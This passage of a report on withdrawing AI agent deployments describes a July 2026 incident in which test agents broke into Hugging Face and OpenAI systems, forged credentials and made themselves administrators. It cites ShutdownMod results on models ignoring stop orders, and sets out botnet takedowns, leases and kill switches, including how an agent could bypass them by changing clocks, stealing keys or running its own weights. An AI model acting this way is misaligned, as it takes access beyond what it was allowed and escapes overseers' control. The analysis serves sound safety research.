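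At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment. All eleven of the attack's main coordinators identified by METR had stopped by early that day. METR thinks an outside process probably killed the runs, because so many ended together and the agents had not discussed running out of budget. It did not examine the ends of the transcripts to confirm this, and it does not know why the runs ended. OpenAI had not yet noticed the attack, so whatever stopped the agents was not a response to it.

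Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July and contacted Modal, which closed off the base there. Some agents noticed that their keys no longer worked. One took the errors as a sign that the service was overloaded and decided to wait.

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer worried about its own data. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, after agents had broken into more of its research infrastructure. Some of these ran on a different internal model. They had found a signing key and code for forging credentials, which earlier agents had left in a part of the store that anyone on the network could read. They used these to make themselves administrators again. This would have worked even if the earlier agents had stopped running and left no hidden program behind.

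On 20 July OpenAI connected the two investigations and began containment. It stopped the ExploitGym tests, disabled 311 message-board repositories, removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created, and blocked outgoing network traffic from the test machines. By 23 July it reported that it had shut down all work with the internal model's family and locked the weights. On 29 July it found and shut down one more version of the model, which was still running with little traffic.

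### The same agents on independent hosts

Several things ended the activity, and not all of them would have worked on agents scattered across independent hosts. The clearest example is the stop on 12 July, when a single process could end hundreds of runs because one operator's systems were managing them. If 700 owners had each run one agent, no comparable process would have existed, and the coordinators would probably have continued that day.

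Hugging Face's action would have worked just as well, because the company controlled its own servers and credentials and could cancel a stolen key without knowing who was running the agent that used it. This would have ended the agents' access to Hugging Face but left them free to attack somebody else. The message board would have been harder to close if the agents had put it on a public site from the start, and METR found that they were already sharing some files through outside services.

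The largest difference concerns the weights. OpenAI could lock up the internal model, a step it completed between 23 and 29 July, because the model had never left its systems, as far as its investigation showed. Responders could not have done this with an open-weight model. They would have had to find each host or cut off the GPUs.

Independence would also have made the operation much harder to start. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and gave some of them budgets large enough to run for days. METR used about $400,000 worth of model access just to investigate what the agents had done. Scattered copies would have had to earn or steal their computing power, and would not have started out together on a network with a shared package store.

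OpenAI could have stopped every run on 8 July, but it reports that the leaders responsible for detection and response did not understand the significance of the message board after the first clean-up. The delay before 20 July therefore had little to do with where the agents ran.

### Active investigations and hidden clusters

A few months earlier, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) had covered a closely related risk, that agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission. METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but could not make it highly robust. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) specifies that they could not hide a deployment of significant scale from an active investigation, or make one withstand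 a high-priority effort to shut it down.

To maintain a hidden deployment, 80,000 Hours explains, the agents would have to keep their credentials working, create backup copies and communicate with them without leaving suspicious traces. If an investigation began, the transcripts, cloud records and bills would all have to be consistent. David Rein, a METR researcher who spent three weeks inside Anthropic playing a hostile model, found monitoring gaps that agents could exploit. He still expected the company to catch a misbehaving model within days, or weeks at most. When METR gave Anthropic's best internal models 16 effective and 16 ineffective strategies for evading the monitors, the models could barely tell them apart.

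The July incident is mostly consistent with this assessment. OpenAI's leaders did not notice the agents for eleven days, and serious containment began within a day of the alert. The incident is weak evidence about robustness, though, because the agents were trying to pass a test, not to survive a shutdown. METR's assessment also covers models from February and March. METR expected robustness to rise substantially in the following months and planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026. The companies took part voluntarily and could withdraw without METR disclosing it, so the result is less reassuring about any company that did not take part.

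In 2024 METR had argued, more pessimistically, that agents operating outside any company could run on many small, hidden clusters of GPUs, which authorities would find impractical to shut down. Two large GPUs use about as much electricity as a portable heater, so a small cluster does not stand out on a power bill. If each group of copies has its own accounts, money and security methods, finding one group gives investigators little help in finding the next. Human hacking networks organised in separate cells have been hard to eliminate for the same reason. This is Baran's condition of independent failure applied to secrecy, and it is just as hard to meet, because one reused password or one supplier who talks could expose many groups together.

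The METR authors disagreed among themselves about the argument, which claims only that such agents would be hard to eliminate. Even if that is true, governments could perhaps keep the agents away from most of the world's GPUs. The agents' position might then worsen as manufacturers and sellers took more care over who received new chips. Survival also does not by itself give the agents the ability to do great damage.

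Sceptics who stress the scarcity of hardware therefore make their strongest case about the number of copies. If every copy needs two large GPUs to itself, 10,000 copies need 20,000 GPUs, and it is hard to see how anyone could buy or steal that many unnoticed. A hundred copies need only 200, a trivial share of the world's supply. Scarcity can keep a population small without making it possible to find the last hundred copies. METR's 2026 finding does not settle whether they could be found, because it concerns companies that can search their own logs and bills.

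The amount of hardware a copy needs is also falling. In Palisade's test, Qwen3.6-27B, which needs one large GPU, copied itself more often than the older Qwen3.5-122B, which needs two.

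## What past takedowns of distributed software show

Police and security researchers have spent decades removing unwanted programs from other people's computers. None of these programs contained a large language model, but several ran on hundreds of thousands of independent hosts.

### The Xerox worm

The Xerox Palo Alto Research Center had more than 100 Alto computers on a local network, and many stood idle at night. In *The "Worm" Programs* (1982), Shoch and Hupp describe the programs they built to use this idle time. Each worm consisted of copies, called segments, on several machines. The segments sent one another regular status reports. If one stopped reporting, the others treated it as failed, searched for an idle machine and sent it a request to load a new segment. They could not force a machine to accept. The worm spread because idle Altos ran a memory test that accepted such requests.

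Shoch and Hupp left a small worm running overnight and found dozens of crashed machines the next morning. When somebody restarted a machine, the worm soon loaded onto it and crashed it again. They suspected that a copy of the worm had become corrupted on its way between machines, so that each new segment crashed immediately and the older segments kept searching for machines to replace it. Nobody could tell which machines still held working segments, and some machines were in locked rooms.

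Shoch and Hupp had worried about something like this and had built an emergency stop into the worm. A separate control program sent a special packet across the network to stop every segment, and it worked. About 100 crashed machines remained around the building. Nobody could restart them over the network, so someone had to walk up to each one.

The operators were able to stop the worm, even though it looked uncontrolled that morning, because they had written every segment and had included the escape before they needed it. They also ran it on their employer's network, where a single packet could reach every machine.

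They later wrote a "worm watcher", a program that could limit a worm's size or shut it down if it grew too large. A broken connection could cause unwanted growth. If the cable between a worm's two segments failed, each segment started a replacement for the other, and the worm had four segments when the cable worked again. After these early troubles the worms ran reliably, one of them for more than a month, until the researchers stopped them.

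### Taking over the command servers

A botnet is a network of infected computers, called bots, that criminals control remotely. In most botnets, the bots collect their orders from command servers. This makes the botnet easy to run, but anyone who takes over the servers can also give the bots orders.

Emotet spread through spam email, and its operators sold access to the infected computers to other criminals, such as ransomware gangs. It was more robust than a simple star network because many of its command servers were themselves infected computers, acting as relays that passed messages up to higher-level servers. *Emotet Redux* (2022), by Black Lotus Labs, the research team of the network company Lumen, puts their share at up to 80 per cent. In Baran's terms the network was decentralised, and it could lose individual relays without much harm.

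Eurojust's *World's most dangerous malware EMOTET disrupted through global action* (2021) describes how investigators from eight countries jointly took control of Emotet's infrastructure in January 2021. Police outside the United States then replaced the malware on servers in their countries with a file they had written. Infected computers downloaded the file during a routine Emotet update, so nobody had to contact the owners or break into each machine. According to the US Department of Justice's *Emotet Botnet Disrupted in International Cyber Operation*, the file cut the computers off from the criminals but did not remove other malware that Emotet had installed.

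The police file also contained an instruction for Emotet to delete itself on 25 April 2021. Roughly one million computers were due to remove it that day, according to SecurityWeek (2021). Investigators had identified about 1.6 million infected computers over more than nine months, but owners had probably cleaned or replaced some of them by April, so the uninstall did not necessarily miss the other 600,000.

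Emotet returned in November 2021, almost ten months after the police took its servers. The Record's *Emotet botnet returns after law enforcement mass-uninstall operation* (2021) reports that another botnet, TrickBot, was installing Emotet on computers it had already infected. Emotet had distributed TrickBot in earlier years. An outside source like TrickBot can therefore restart a population after responders have removed every copy.

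By March 2022 the new Emotet had infected about 130,000 computers, 8 per cent of the earlier total, in 179 countries. Far fewer were active at once. Black Lotus Labs saw that number fall to 2,855 after 4 March and then climb to 6,435. Emotet's activity dropped again that July, but ITPro's *Hundreds of thousands of Emotet attacks spotted daily after four-month hiatus* (2022) reports that it resumed in November. The uninstall had removed most or all of the earlier copies, but the people who knew how to make more were still free.

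The FBI used a similar method against Qakbot in August 2023. After gaining access to the botnet's infrastructure, it identified more than 700,000 infected computers, over 200,000 of them in the United States. It redirected their traffic through its own servers, which sent the computers a command to download an uninstaller. The US Department of Justice's *Qakbot Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Takedown* also announced the seizure of $8.6 million in cryptocurrency. The announcement does not give the number of computers that ran the uninstaller.

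Accounts differ on what happened next, but in both the group carried on after the takedown removed its botnet. Jessica Lyons, a journalist at The Register, wrote that the botnet was back within three months. The US Department of Justice's *Leader of Qakbot Malware Conspiracy Indicted for Involvement in Global Ransomware* alleges that Rustam Gallyamov, the group's leader, and his partners stopped relying on a botnet and instead tricked companies' employees into letting them in, most recently in January 2025.

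### Sinkholes and lingering infections

A sinkhole is a computer that defenders run to receive infected machines' messages in place of the criminals' command server. Defenders can set one up by taking over the server's domain name or IP address. The infected machines then keep connecting but get no orders from the criminals. The sinkhole also records where the connections come from, so defenders can count the infections and warn the owners.

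Conficker, which appeared in November 2008, shows how long infections can last under a sinkhole. It reached millions of computers through a Windows flaw that Microsoft had fixed the month before. Each copy calculated 250 domain names a day and checked them for instructions, so the criminals had to register only one. Defenders worked out how the names were calculated and registered them first.

The criminals then released a version that calculated 50,000 names a day, and the defenders persuaded domain registries around the world to block or hand over those names too. This relied more on cooperation between companies and registries than on police powers. The effort denied the criminals most of their control, and they eventually abandoned the botnet. But the defenders could not send an uninstall command, because Conficker accepted only programs signed with its makers' secret key. Six years later,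 nearly a million computers still carried it.

Defenders did have an uninstall command for PlugX, a spying tool. In about 2020 the Chinese hacking group Mustang Panda released a version that copied itself onto USB flash drives. It spread around the world, and the operators later abandoned one of its command addresses. In September 2023 Félix Aimé and Charles Meslay of the French security company Sekoia acquired that address for $7. *Unplugging PlugX* (Aimé and Meslay, 2024) reports that their sinkhole was soon receiving about 1,000 requests a second.

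Over six months, 2.5 million different internet addresses contacted the sinkhole, but only 90,000 to 100,000 did so on any one day. Internet providers often give a home computer a new address, so the six-month count can include the same machine many times. The daily figure is a better guide to the number of active copies. Aimé and Meslay considered the botnet small.

PlugX had a built-in command to delete itself, and its encryption was too weak to stop outsiders from sending that command. The same single reply from the sinkhole could clean any of the infected computers. However, the worm remained on infected flash drives and could return when somebody plugged one in. A more elaborate method could also clean a drive, but only if the drive was connected at the time, and this method would have changed the owner's files. SecurityWeek's *Self-Spreading PlugX USB Drive Malware Plagues Over 90k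 IP Addresses* points out that computers without an internet connection would never receive either command.

Sekoia offered the sinkhole's records to national authorities and let each country decide whether the command should be sent. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Campaign Targets PlugX Malware with Innovative Portal*, 34 countries asked for the records, 22 expressed interest in cleaning computers, and ten took part. French prosecutors and police supervised the campaign, which sent 59,475 cleaning messages to 5,539 addresses. That is almost 11 messages per address, perhaps because several infected computers shared an address or because flash drives kept reinfecting them.

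In the United States, the FBI tested the command to make sure it would not disturb legitimate programs. It then obtained the first of nine successive warrants in August 2024. By the time the last expired on 3 January 2025, the FBI had deleted PlugX from about 4,258 computers and networks. According to the US Department of Justice's *Justice Department and FBI Conduct International Operation to Delete Malware*, the FBI was also notifying the owners through their internet providers.

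The two campaigns together reached fewer than 10,000 computers or addresses, about a tenth of the number that contacted the sinkhole on a typical day, though the comparison is rough because addresses and computers don't match one to one. More than 15 months after defenders gained control of the command address for $7, most of the infections were probably still there. The delay was mainly legal, since disinfecting a computer took only one message.

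### Botnets without a centre

Some criminals responded to takedowns by building peer-to-peer botnets, in which bots pass orders to one another. Each bot keeps a peer list, the addresses of other bots it can contact. These botnets have no command server to seize, and they can survive the loss of many bots for the reasons Baran gave.

Rossow, Andriesse and colleagues (2013), in *SoK*, tested how well this works on the eleven peer-to-peer botnets that were active in November 2012. They first counted the bots in two ways. A crawler asked known bots for their peer lists, then asked the bots on those lists for theirs, and so on. A sensor joined the network as a fake bot and waited for other bots to contact it.

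For the larger of two botnets running the malware Sality, the crawler found 22,351 addresses in a day and the sensor found 912,090. Most of the bots were behind home routers or firewalls, which let a computer make outgoing connections but block unsolicited incoming ones. These bots rarely appeared on Sality's peer lists, so the crawler rarely found them. Cleaning every computer on the crawler's list would have missed at least 97 per cent of the addresses the sensor found.

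Rossow and colleagues then tested ways to disrupt the botnets. Sinkholing is harder without a command server, because defenders have to change the peer lists of the bots themselves. It takes three steps:

1. The defenders place their own machines on as many peer lists as possible.
2. They replace the other entries with false ones, until each bot knows the defenders' machines and no working bots.
3. They block any backup channel through which the bots could find one another again.

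If a sinkholing attack succeeds, every bot keeps running and its links still work, but they all lead to the defenders. The distributed network has become a star with the sinkhole at its centre. Baran's calculations do not cover such an attack, because they assume that an enemy destroys stations or links. Peer-to-peer bots are vulnerable to it because they have to accept information from unknown machines. Verifying membership would normally require some central authority, which the criminals were trying to avoid.

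The results varied widely. Researchers had sinkholed two versions of the spam botnet Kelihos, in September 2011 and March 2012, but by the time of the study a third version was running with much the same weaknesses. ZeroAccess was among the longest-lived botnets but was also fairly easy to sinkhole, so its long life was not good evidence that it was hard to stop.

Sality and the peer-to-peer version of Zeus, which stole banking passwords, were much harder to take down. A Sality bot scored its peers by how reliably they answered and kept the ones with good scores, so newcomers could not easily replace them. Zeus blocked any address that contacted it too often. If a Zeus bot had received no update for seven days, it tried a built-in list of addresses, then a set of 1,000 domain names that changed every week. So even a successful attack on its peer lists might disrupt the botnet for only a week.

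Defenders could seldom uninstall the malware remotely. All the active botnets checked that commands carried the operators' digital signature, so defenders could not forge a command to delete it. They would have had to capture the signing key or exploit a flaw in the bot's code. Rossow and colleagues wrote that security researchers at the time considered exploiting such flaws unethical, because a mistake could damage the owner's computer.

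Rossow and colleagues also tried isolating single bots instead of redirecting them. A bot behind a home router could stay isolated indefinitely, because no other bot could contact it. A bot that accepted incoming calls recovered quickly, since others still had its address. They preferred redirecting bots, known as sinkholing, because defenders who split a botnet into pieces can no longer monitor it to find out whose computers need cleaning.

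Researchers concluded that stopping Zeus would take an attack on the peer lists together with action by several domain registries. In June 2014 the FBI and its foreign partners, with the help of US court orders, did both to the botnet, by then widely known as GameOver Zeus. Officials estimated that it had infected between 500,000 and a million computers. The network's design made the takedown more difficult but did not prevent it. The operation redirected the bots to a server under the authorities' control, and about six weeks later officials reported that the number of infected computers had fallen by 31 per cent. By then criminals were already spreading a new version that did not use the peer-to-peer network.

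### Owners who want the software

In all the criminal cases, the owners of the infected computers were on the defenders' side, or would have been if they had known about the infection. BitTorrent and Bitcoin have lasted longer than most botnets partly because their users choose to run them.

BitTorrent is a file-sharing system in which users download pieces of a file from one another. It first relied on servers called trackers to help users find one another, and courts ordered the closure of many sites that ran trackers or listed pirated files. Later versions let users find one another without a tracker. A file remains available as long as the connected users together have all its pieces.

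Bitcoin is a digital currency whose users keep copies of a shared record of payments. People called miners run specialized computers that compete to add new entries. In 2021 China, which had about half of the world's mining capacity, banned mining. The network's computing power fell by roughly half within weeks but recovered by the end of the year, as miners moved their machines abroad and others expanded. Owners elsewhere had a financial reason to replace the hosts that the Chinese government had removed.

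Whether owners want the software affects both how quickly police can remove it and how the law applies. If police delete Bitcoin software from a willing owner's computer, the owner can install it again the same day. The PlugX warrants covered malware that the owners typically did not know about, and the FBI checked that deleting it would not affect anything the owners wanted. Somebody who installed OpenClaw on purpose wants the agent, so police would need a reason to act against that person, and a court might have to consider each owner separately.

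Willing owners can also make removal easier. They know the software is there and can delete it in a minute, whereas many Conficker victims never found out about it. Even inside Xerox, Shoch and Hupp depended on their colleagues' goodwill. To reassure them, they left disk-writing code out of the worms, since damaging somebody's files would have lost them the use of the machines. If an agent installed by 50,000 people begins to empty their bank accounts, most will remove it without a court order. A few may keep a harmful agent because it harms only other people.

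### Television boxes and an AI assistant

Recent takedowns have followed a similar course. In March 2026 an international operation dismantled the command servers of four botnets, Aisuru, KimWolf, JackSkid and Mossad, which had infected more than three million devices such as webcams and routers. *4 Major Botnets Dismantled* (Apostol, 2026) reports that the operators had used the botnets to flood American military systems with traffic. KimWolf alone had infected more than two million Android streaming devices and smart televisions. According to *US seizes command centres for four massive botnets controlling 3 million devices* (2026), the infected devices stayed online after the takedown, and many could still be infected by another botnet.

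These are among the household devices covered by Anthropic's October warning, and the botnets show that attackers can already reach very large numbers of them.

A takedown can also miss a related group of hosts. In January 2024, the FBI disrupted a botnet used by the Chinese hacking group Volt Typhoon. The botnet's main cluster then became largely defunct, but a related cluster grew to more than 1,500 routers and other devices, as The Executive Brief's *Volt Typhoon botnet rebounds with 1,500 routers* reports.

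Criminals have begun to use AI to run botnets, although in the clearest case a person directed the model and it did not spread by itself. Trend Micro's *Six Minutes to Compromise* analysed more than 200 logs of a Russian-speaking criminal's sessions with Google's Gemini model. He described what he wanted in plain Russian, and the model designed, wrote, installed and corrected the software. The model moved a live botnet to a new command server in six minutes. Trend Micro calculated that the criminal did 11 per cent of the work.

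Three text files totalling about five kilobytes were enough to restore the whole arrangement. One told the model to act as an authorised security tester, and the others described the command system and how to install it. CybersecAsia concluded that a takedown would not end the operation for long. This is plausible if the takedown removes only a server, but less so if Google closed the criminal's account and other providers also refused to help. The model refused at least one request, to build a self-spreading "agent-bomb".

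### Control and cleaning

The table compares the main cases. The number of hosts is not measured in the same way in each.

| Case | Hosts | What defenders used | Authority | Copies removed | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xerox worm | About 100 | Built-in stop packet | The worm's own makers | All stopped | Only in controlled tests |
| Conficker | Millions | Domain names | Agreements with registries | Nearly a million left after six years | Abandoned by its operators |
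| GameOver Zeus, 2014 | 500,000 to 1 million | Peer lists and domain names | US court orders | 31% in about six weeks | New version within weeks |
| Emotet, 2021 | 1.6 million over nine months | Command servers and the update system | Police powers in several countries | Uninstall sent to about 1 million | After ten months |
| Qakbot, 2023 | More than 700,000 | Command servers | US-led police operation | Uninstaller sent, number removed not announced | Group continued by other means |
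| PlugX, 2023–2025 | 90,000 to 100,000 addresses a day | Abandoned server address | Nine US warrants, and French-led action abroad | Roughly a tenth | Still spreads by flash drive |

In every case, defenders found something that most or all of the copies depended on. They could then break the operators' control quickly, though the investigation beforehand may have been long. Cleaning the hosts was slow for Conficker, GameOver Zeus and PlugX. It took only months for Emotet, because the malware's own update system delivered the uninstall, but the operators later rebuilt the botnet.

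These cases probably make takedowns look easier than they are, because police announce the operations that work but not the botnets that nobody has managed to disrupt. The survey by Rossow and colleagues helps correct for this because it covered every peer-to-peer botnet they knew to be active, including Sality, which had lasted for about five years. They found that each was open to at least one kind of attack, but they did not attempt a full takedown of any.

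### How AI agents would differ

Emotet and Qakbot could run unnoticed on an old office computer. An agent that carries its own weights needs a GPU, and a model that fills most of a gaming card's memory slows down the owner's games and makes the fans run. Such agents would therefore have far fewer machines to run on than Conficker had, and would be easier to notice.

This advantage is smaller if the agents also use weaker hosts. A botnet of television boxes could hide where the agents' traffic came from, store their files or pass on their messages. Removing the boxes would hinder the agents but would not stop those running on GPU hosts.

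The ability to adapt would make agents harder to shut down. Conficker spread mainly through one flaw, and installing Microsoft's patch protected a computer from that method. Closing one flaw would protect fewer computers against an agent like the laboratory worm in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, which chooses a method for each target. A PlugX copy will keep contacting the same dead address for years, but an agent might notice that its messages were going to a sinkhole and look for another channel.

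The larger difference is that Emotet depended on people to rebuild it. The bots left behind after the takedown could not write a new version or find a partner like TrickBot, and the people who did took almost ten months. Arresting those people, or cutting them off from their bots, could therefore leave the remaining copies fairly harmless. Every copy of a capable agent would have the operator's skills, so a single copy that responders missed might be able to start again by itself.

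This makes slow cleaning more dangerous. After defenders took over PlugX's command address, they could clean a tenth of the infected computers while the rest received no orders. The agents in the earlier example last a week on average and copy themselves 10 per cent faster than responders remove them. If they lost a tenth of their number, they would replace it in about a week.

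## Stop orders, expiring permissions and other ways to withdraw a deployment

The police had to take over the criminals' update system before they could uninstall Emotet. A company that runs its own agents can build a stop mechanism into them before it starts the first copy, as Shoch and Hupp did with their worm.

### The stop order

A stop order is a message that tells each copy to shut down. It has to reach every copy, and each copy has to be able to tell it from a forgery and then obey it.

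Baran designed his network to carry short orders to scattered stations after an attack, and a stop order is a message of this kind. Good connections between copies of an agent therefore help an operator whose orders the copies accept. Suppose 1,000 copies pass messages to one another, and damage leaves 900 in one connected group and 100 outside it. A stop order sent into the group reaches the 900, but the other 100 do not receive it and keep running.

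If an operator sends a stop order to each copy separately, the order misses any copy that is not on the operator's list, and many companies do not have a complete list. MuleSoft, a Salesforce company, cites a survey of 306 heads of information security in which fewer than half could identify every AI agent running in their organisation. MuleSoft has an interest in the problem because it sells a tool for finding agents.

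Forgery is a problem because agents read emails, web pages and files written by strangers. If a copy stops whenever it reads "stop now", anyone can shut it down. The usual remedy is a digital signature. The operator signs the order with a secret key, and each copy checks the signature with a matching public key. Conficker's makers protected their botnet from defenders in the same way.

### Whether agents obey

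In October 2026, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues tested in *ShutdownMod* whether agents stop when told to. They took recordings of agents and developers working on programming tasks, cut each one off partway through and added a request to shut down. They then gave the result to a model as if the model were in the middle of the job. The model could stop, postpone, refuse, or first use a tool to check the request's signature.

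Seven models each attempted 150 tasks, with six versions of the request and ten stopping points per task, for 63,000 tests in all. The versions included a plain "stop now", an emergency halt ordered by a human overseer, and a warning that the agent had almost used up its budget.

The first three columns of figures in the table show how often each model failed to comply when it could check the signature. The fourth comes from a smaller set of tests without a signature check. For the last column, the researchers hid a false stop request in data the agent read during a task, again without a signature check.

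| Model | Fixing bugs | Command-line tasks | Real developers' sessions | Command-line tasks, no signature check | False requests obeyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.9% | 11.7% | 6.1% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3.6% | 8.5% | 1.7% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.3% | 3.9% | 1.8% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.6% | 1.1% | 0% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0% | 0.4% | 0% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
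| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0% | 0.3% | 0% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.1% | 0% | 0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

Without signatures, most models either ignored too many genuine stop requests or obeyed too many false ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro seldom ignored a genuine request but also stopped for most of the false ones. Qwen 3.8 27B stopped for none of the false requests but ignored almost half of the genuine ones. Adding the signature check made nearly every model comply more often, and the share of requests that Fable 5 ignored on command-line tasks fell from 23 per cent to zero.

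The models' stated reasons for carrying on varied. On command-line tasks, 39 per cent of the non-compliant responses described the request as suspicious. Most of these came from Qwen, which seldom used the tool that would have shown whether the request was genuine. In the developers' sessions, the most common reason was that the task took priority. After one budget warning, Kimi K3 wrote, "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget".

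In the developers' sessions, 61 per cent of non-compliant responses came after the tool had confirmed the signature, so doubt about who sent the request does not explain all of the non-compliance. The reasons the models wrote, as sorted by another model, may not be what caused the behaviour.

The tests measured a single response, and the researchers did not let the models run their task commands or shut anything down. Biyani and colleagues also point out that an agent that talked its operator out of ever sending a stop order would score as fully obedient. Models may also behave better when they recognise a test. Two other models acting as judges easily recognised the bug-fixing and command-line transcripts as tests, but found the developers' sessions about as natural as transcripts of real use. The figures for those sessions are probably the best guide to ordinary work.

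Even a very low rate of disobedience matters when an order has to work on every copy. If each of 1,000 copies has a 0.1 per cent chance of ignoring the order, independently of the others, there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one carries on.

An operator can avoid this problem by having the hosting service or the harness end the process without asking the model, as probably happened to many of OpenAI's agents in July. The results in *ShutdownMod* therefore matter most when the sender can only send the model a message.

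### Permissions that expire

The operator still needs a connection to the host to end the process. If a cable fails or someone blocks the host's traffic, no order from the operator can reach the copy there.

Computer scientists had the same problem with shared files. In the 1980s, workstations kept local copies of files to avoid fetching them from a server each time. When a file changed, the server had to make sure nobody kept using the old version. One system, Andrew, sent each workstation a notice, but a workstation that missed it could keep using the old file until it next contacted the server, up to ten minutes later.

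Gray and Cheriton (1989), in *Leases*, proposed a permission that expires on its own. The server gives a workstation a lease of, say, ten seconds, during which the server cannot change the file without the workstation's approval. After that, the workstation has to ask again before using its copy. If the server cannot reach the workstation, it waits for the lease to expire and then changes the file without a reply, since the workstation's permission has ended.

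An operator can let each copy of an agent run only while it holds a valid lease. The copy sends a regular message, often called a heartbeat, and the operator's server replies with a renewal. To withdraw the deployment, the operator stops sending renewals, and each copy stops when its lease expires. A copy that has lost its connection also stops, even though a stop order could not reach it.

A lease can also work without a list of copies. For files that many workstations used, Gray and Cheriton suggested that the server broadcast renewals to everyone at regular intervals, so it didn't need to know who held the leases. To withdraw permission for a group of files, the server would leave that group out of the next broadcast. An operator that withdrew agents' permission the same way would also stop copies it had forgotten about.

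### A one-hour lease

Suppose every lease lasts an hour and each copy renews its lease every 20 minutes. A copy that loses its connection can run for another 40 to 60 minutes, depending on how recently it renewed. If the operator stops all renewals at noon, the first copies stop at 12:40 and the last at 13:00.

A broken renewal server has the same effect on the copies as a withdrawal. If the server fails at noon but works again by 12:40, no copy stops. If the repair takes until 12:50, about half of the copies will have stopped. If it takes until 13:00, all of them will have stopped, and the operator will have accidentally shut down its own service.

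A longer lease makes such accidents rarer but slows withdrawal. The table assumes 10,000 copies, each renewing after a third of its lease.

| Length of lease | Longest time a cut-off copy runs | Longest server failure that stops no copy | Renewals the server must handle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 5 minutes | 3 minutes 20 seconds | 100 a second |
| 1 hour | 1 hour | 40 minutes | 8 a second |
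| 1 day | 1 day | 16 hours | 1 every 3 seconds |

The right lease length depends on how much harm a copy could do before its lease ran out, compared with the harm an interruption would cause. A company whose agents can transfer money might choose five minutes and spend more on keeping the server running. A day might be short enough for agents that only sort old documents. In either case, the operator can also send a stop order. Copies that receive it stop within seconds, and the rest stop when their leases run out.

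A single renewal server is the kind of centre that Baran wanted to remove. Five independent servers, any of which could renew a lease, would be more reliable, but the operator would have to switch off all five to withdraw the agents. A compromise is to require renewals from three of the five. The service survives the failure of any two servers, and the operator can end it by switching off any three.

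### Who enforces the lease

A lease can stop a copy only if the agent cannot disable or bypass the mechanism that enforces it. If the harness checks the time and closes the program when the lease expires, an agent with administrator access to its host could delete the check or start another copy without it.

An agent could also change the clock. Gray and Cheriton's method depends on reasonably accurate clocks, because a workstation with a slow clock may go on using a lease after it has expired on the server. A clock that runs 1 per cent slow adds only 36 seconds to a one-hour lease, but an agent that sets the clock back by 50 minutes every 50 minutes never reaches the end of its lease.

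The hosting company can enforce the lease instead by deleting the virtual machine when the lease expires, or the model provider can enforce it by refusing requests without a current lease. Both use their own clocks, which the agent cannot change unless it breaks into their systems. An agent that stole the signing key could renew its own lease. Neither method works on a copy that has its own weights and runs on a stranger's computer.

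### Revoking credentials

Many companies already use leases in the form of access tokens, credentials that let a program use a service until they expire. An administrator who wants to stop an agent can refuse it new tokens and revoke the old ones.

Disabling an AI agent and revoking its tokens are separate steps. Okta, a company that manages logins for other businesses, describes a kill switch for AI agents that an administrator operates by hand. The administrator disables the agent's record, the application linked to it and the server that authorises it. The agent then cannot get new tokens, but the ones it already holds remain valid until they expire, unless the administrator also revokes them. With one-hour tokens, an agent could keep working for up to an hour after it was disabled. Some services check only a token's signature and expiry time, so they accept a revoked token until it expires.

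MuleSoft's Agent Kill Switch works at a gateway through which a company's agents send requests to models. An operator can halt a single request, session or agent, or a whole customer account. A soft stop lets the agent finish work in progress, while a hard stop cuts off its traffic at once. The product also revokes the agent's tokens, and the operator can reverse all of this after a false alarm.

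MuleSoft promises that the order holds even if an agent tries to evade it, which is plausible for agents that have no other route to a model. According to MuleSoft's *Detect and Contain Rogue Agents*, for the switch to work, the company must have registered the agent and applied the blocking rule to every model connection it wants to protect. The identity on the block list must also match the agent's exactly. An agent that has stolen a key to another provider, or that runs its own weights, bypasses the gateway.

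### Thirty minutes to decide

All these methods wait for somebody to decide to use them, which OpenAI was slow to do in July 2026.

In August OpenAI made pausing the default when staff are unsure whether a security alarm is real. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a monitoring system in which detectors first inspect the model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text. They pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which examine the agent's actions and reasoning. If the system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. The teams are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

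This puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue. As with a lease, the work goes on only if somebody approves it, but here people still have to pause it. Axios reports that OpenAI's goal is "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues."

The 30 minutes also begin only with the alert, which OpenAI aims to issue within 30 minutes after its monitoring first flags a concern. An hour may therefore pass before anyone stops the agent. In Palisade's chain of copies, that was enough time to make one new copy. An hour is still much better than the eleven days in July.

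The rule applies to training and tests in which models at least as capable as OpenAI's Sol use tools, and to all tool use by the more capable Astra. The monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing power those models need.

A response rule doesn't help if the monitors miss the behaviour that should trigger it. Anthropic tested its own monitoring on 40 simulated attacks, running each one ten times. According to Axios, the monitors missed 20 of the attacks every time and caught only eight every time.

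### Chips that need a licence

A lease enforced by the chip could stop even a copy that carries its own weights. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed AI chips that would need a valid "operating license" to run. The issuer could stop a chip by not renewing its licence. Axios reports that versions of the technology exist but that the think tank considers them too vulnerable to sophisticated attacks.

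Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) are more pessimistic in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*. They give a low readiness grade, meaning that no working prototype exists, to controls built into chips and to monitoring or restricting consumer computers. They give their highest grade to data-centre controls, including switches that turn off a centre's chips. The easiest hardware switch to build is therefore in the places where an operator or hosting company can already turn off the machines.

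A licence also applies to a chip whatever program it is running, so a copy that breaks into somebody's GPU runs under that person's valid licence. Suppose 100 copies are hidden on 100 different GPUs among 100,000 licensed ones, and nobody knows which. Refusing every renewal would stop all the copies, but it would also stop legitimate work on the other 99,900 GPUs. A government might accept that loss in an extreme emergency, but not to stop a spam campaign. Chips sold without the licensing mechanism would still work, and countries would have to agree to build it into all new ones.

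### Agents that many people have installed

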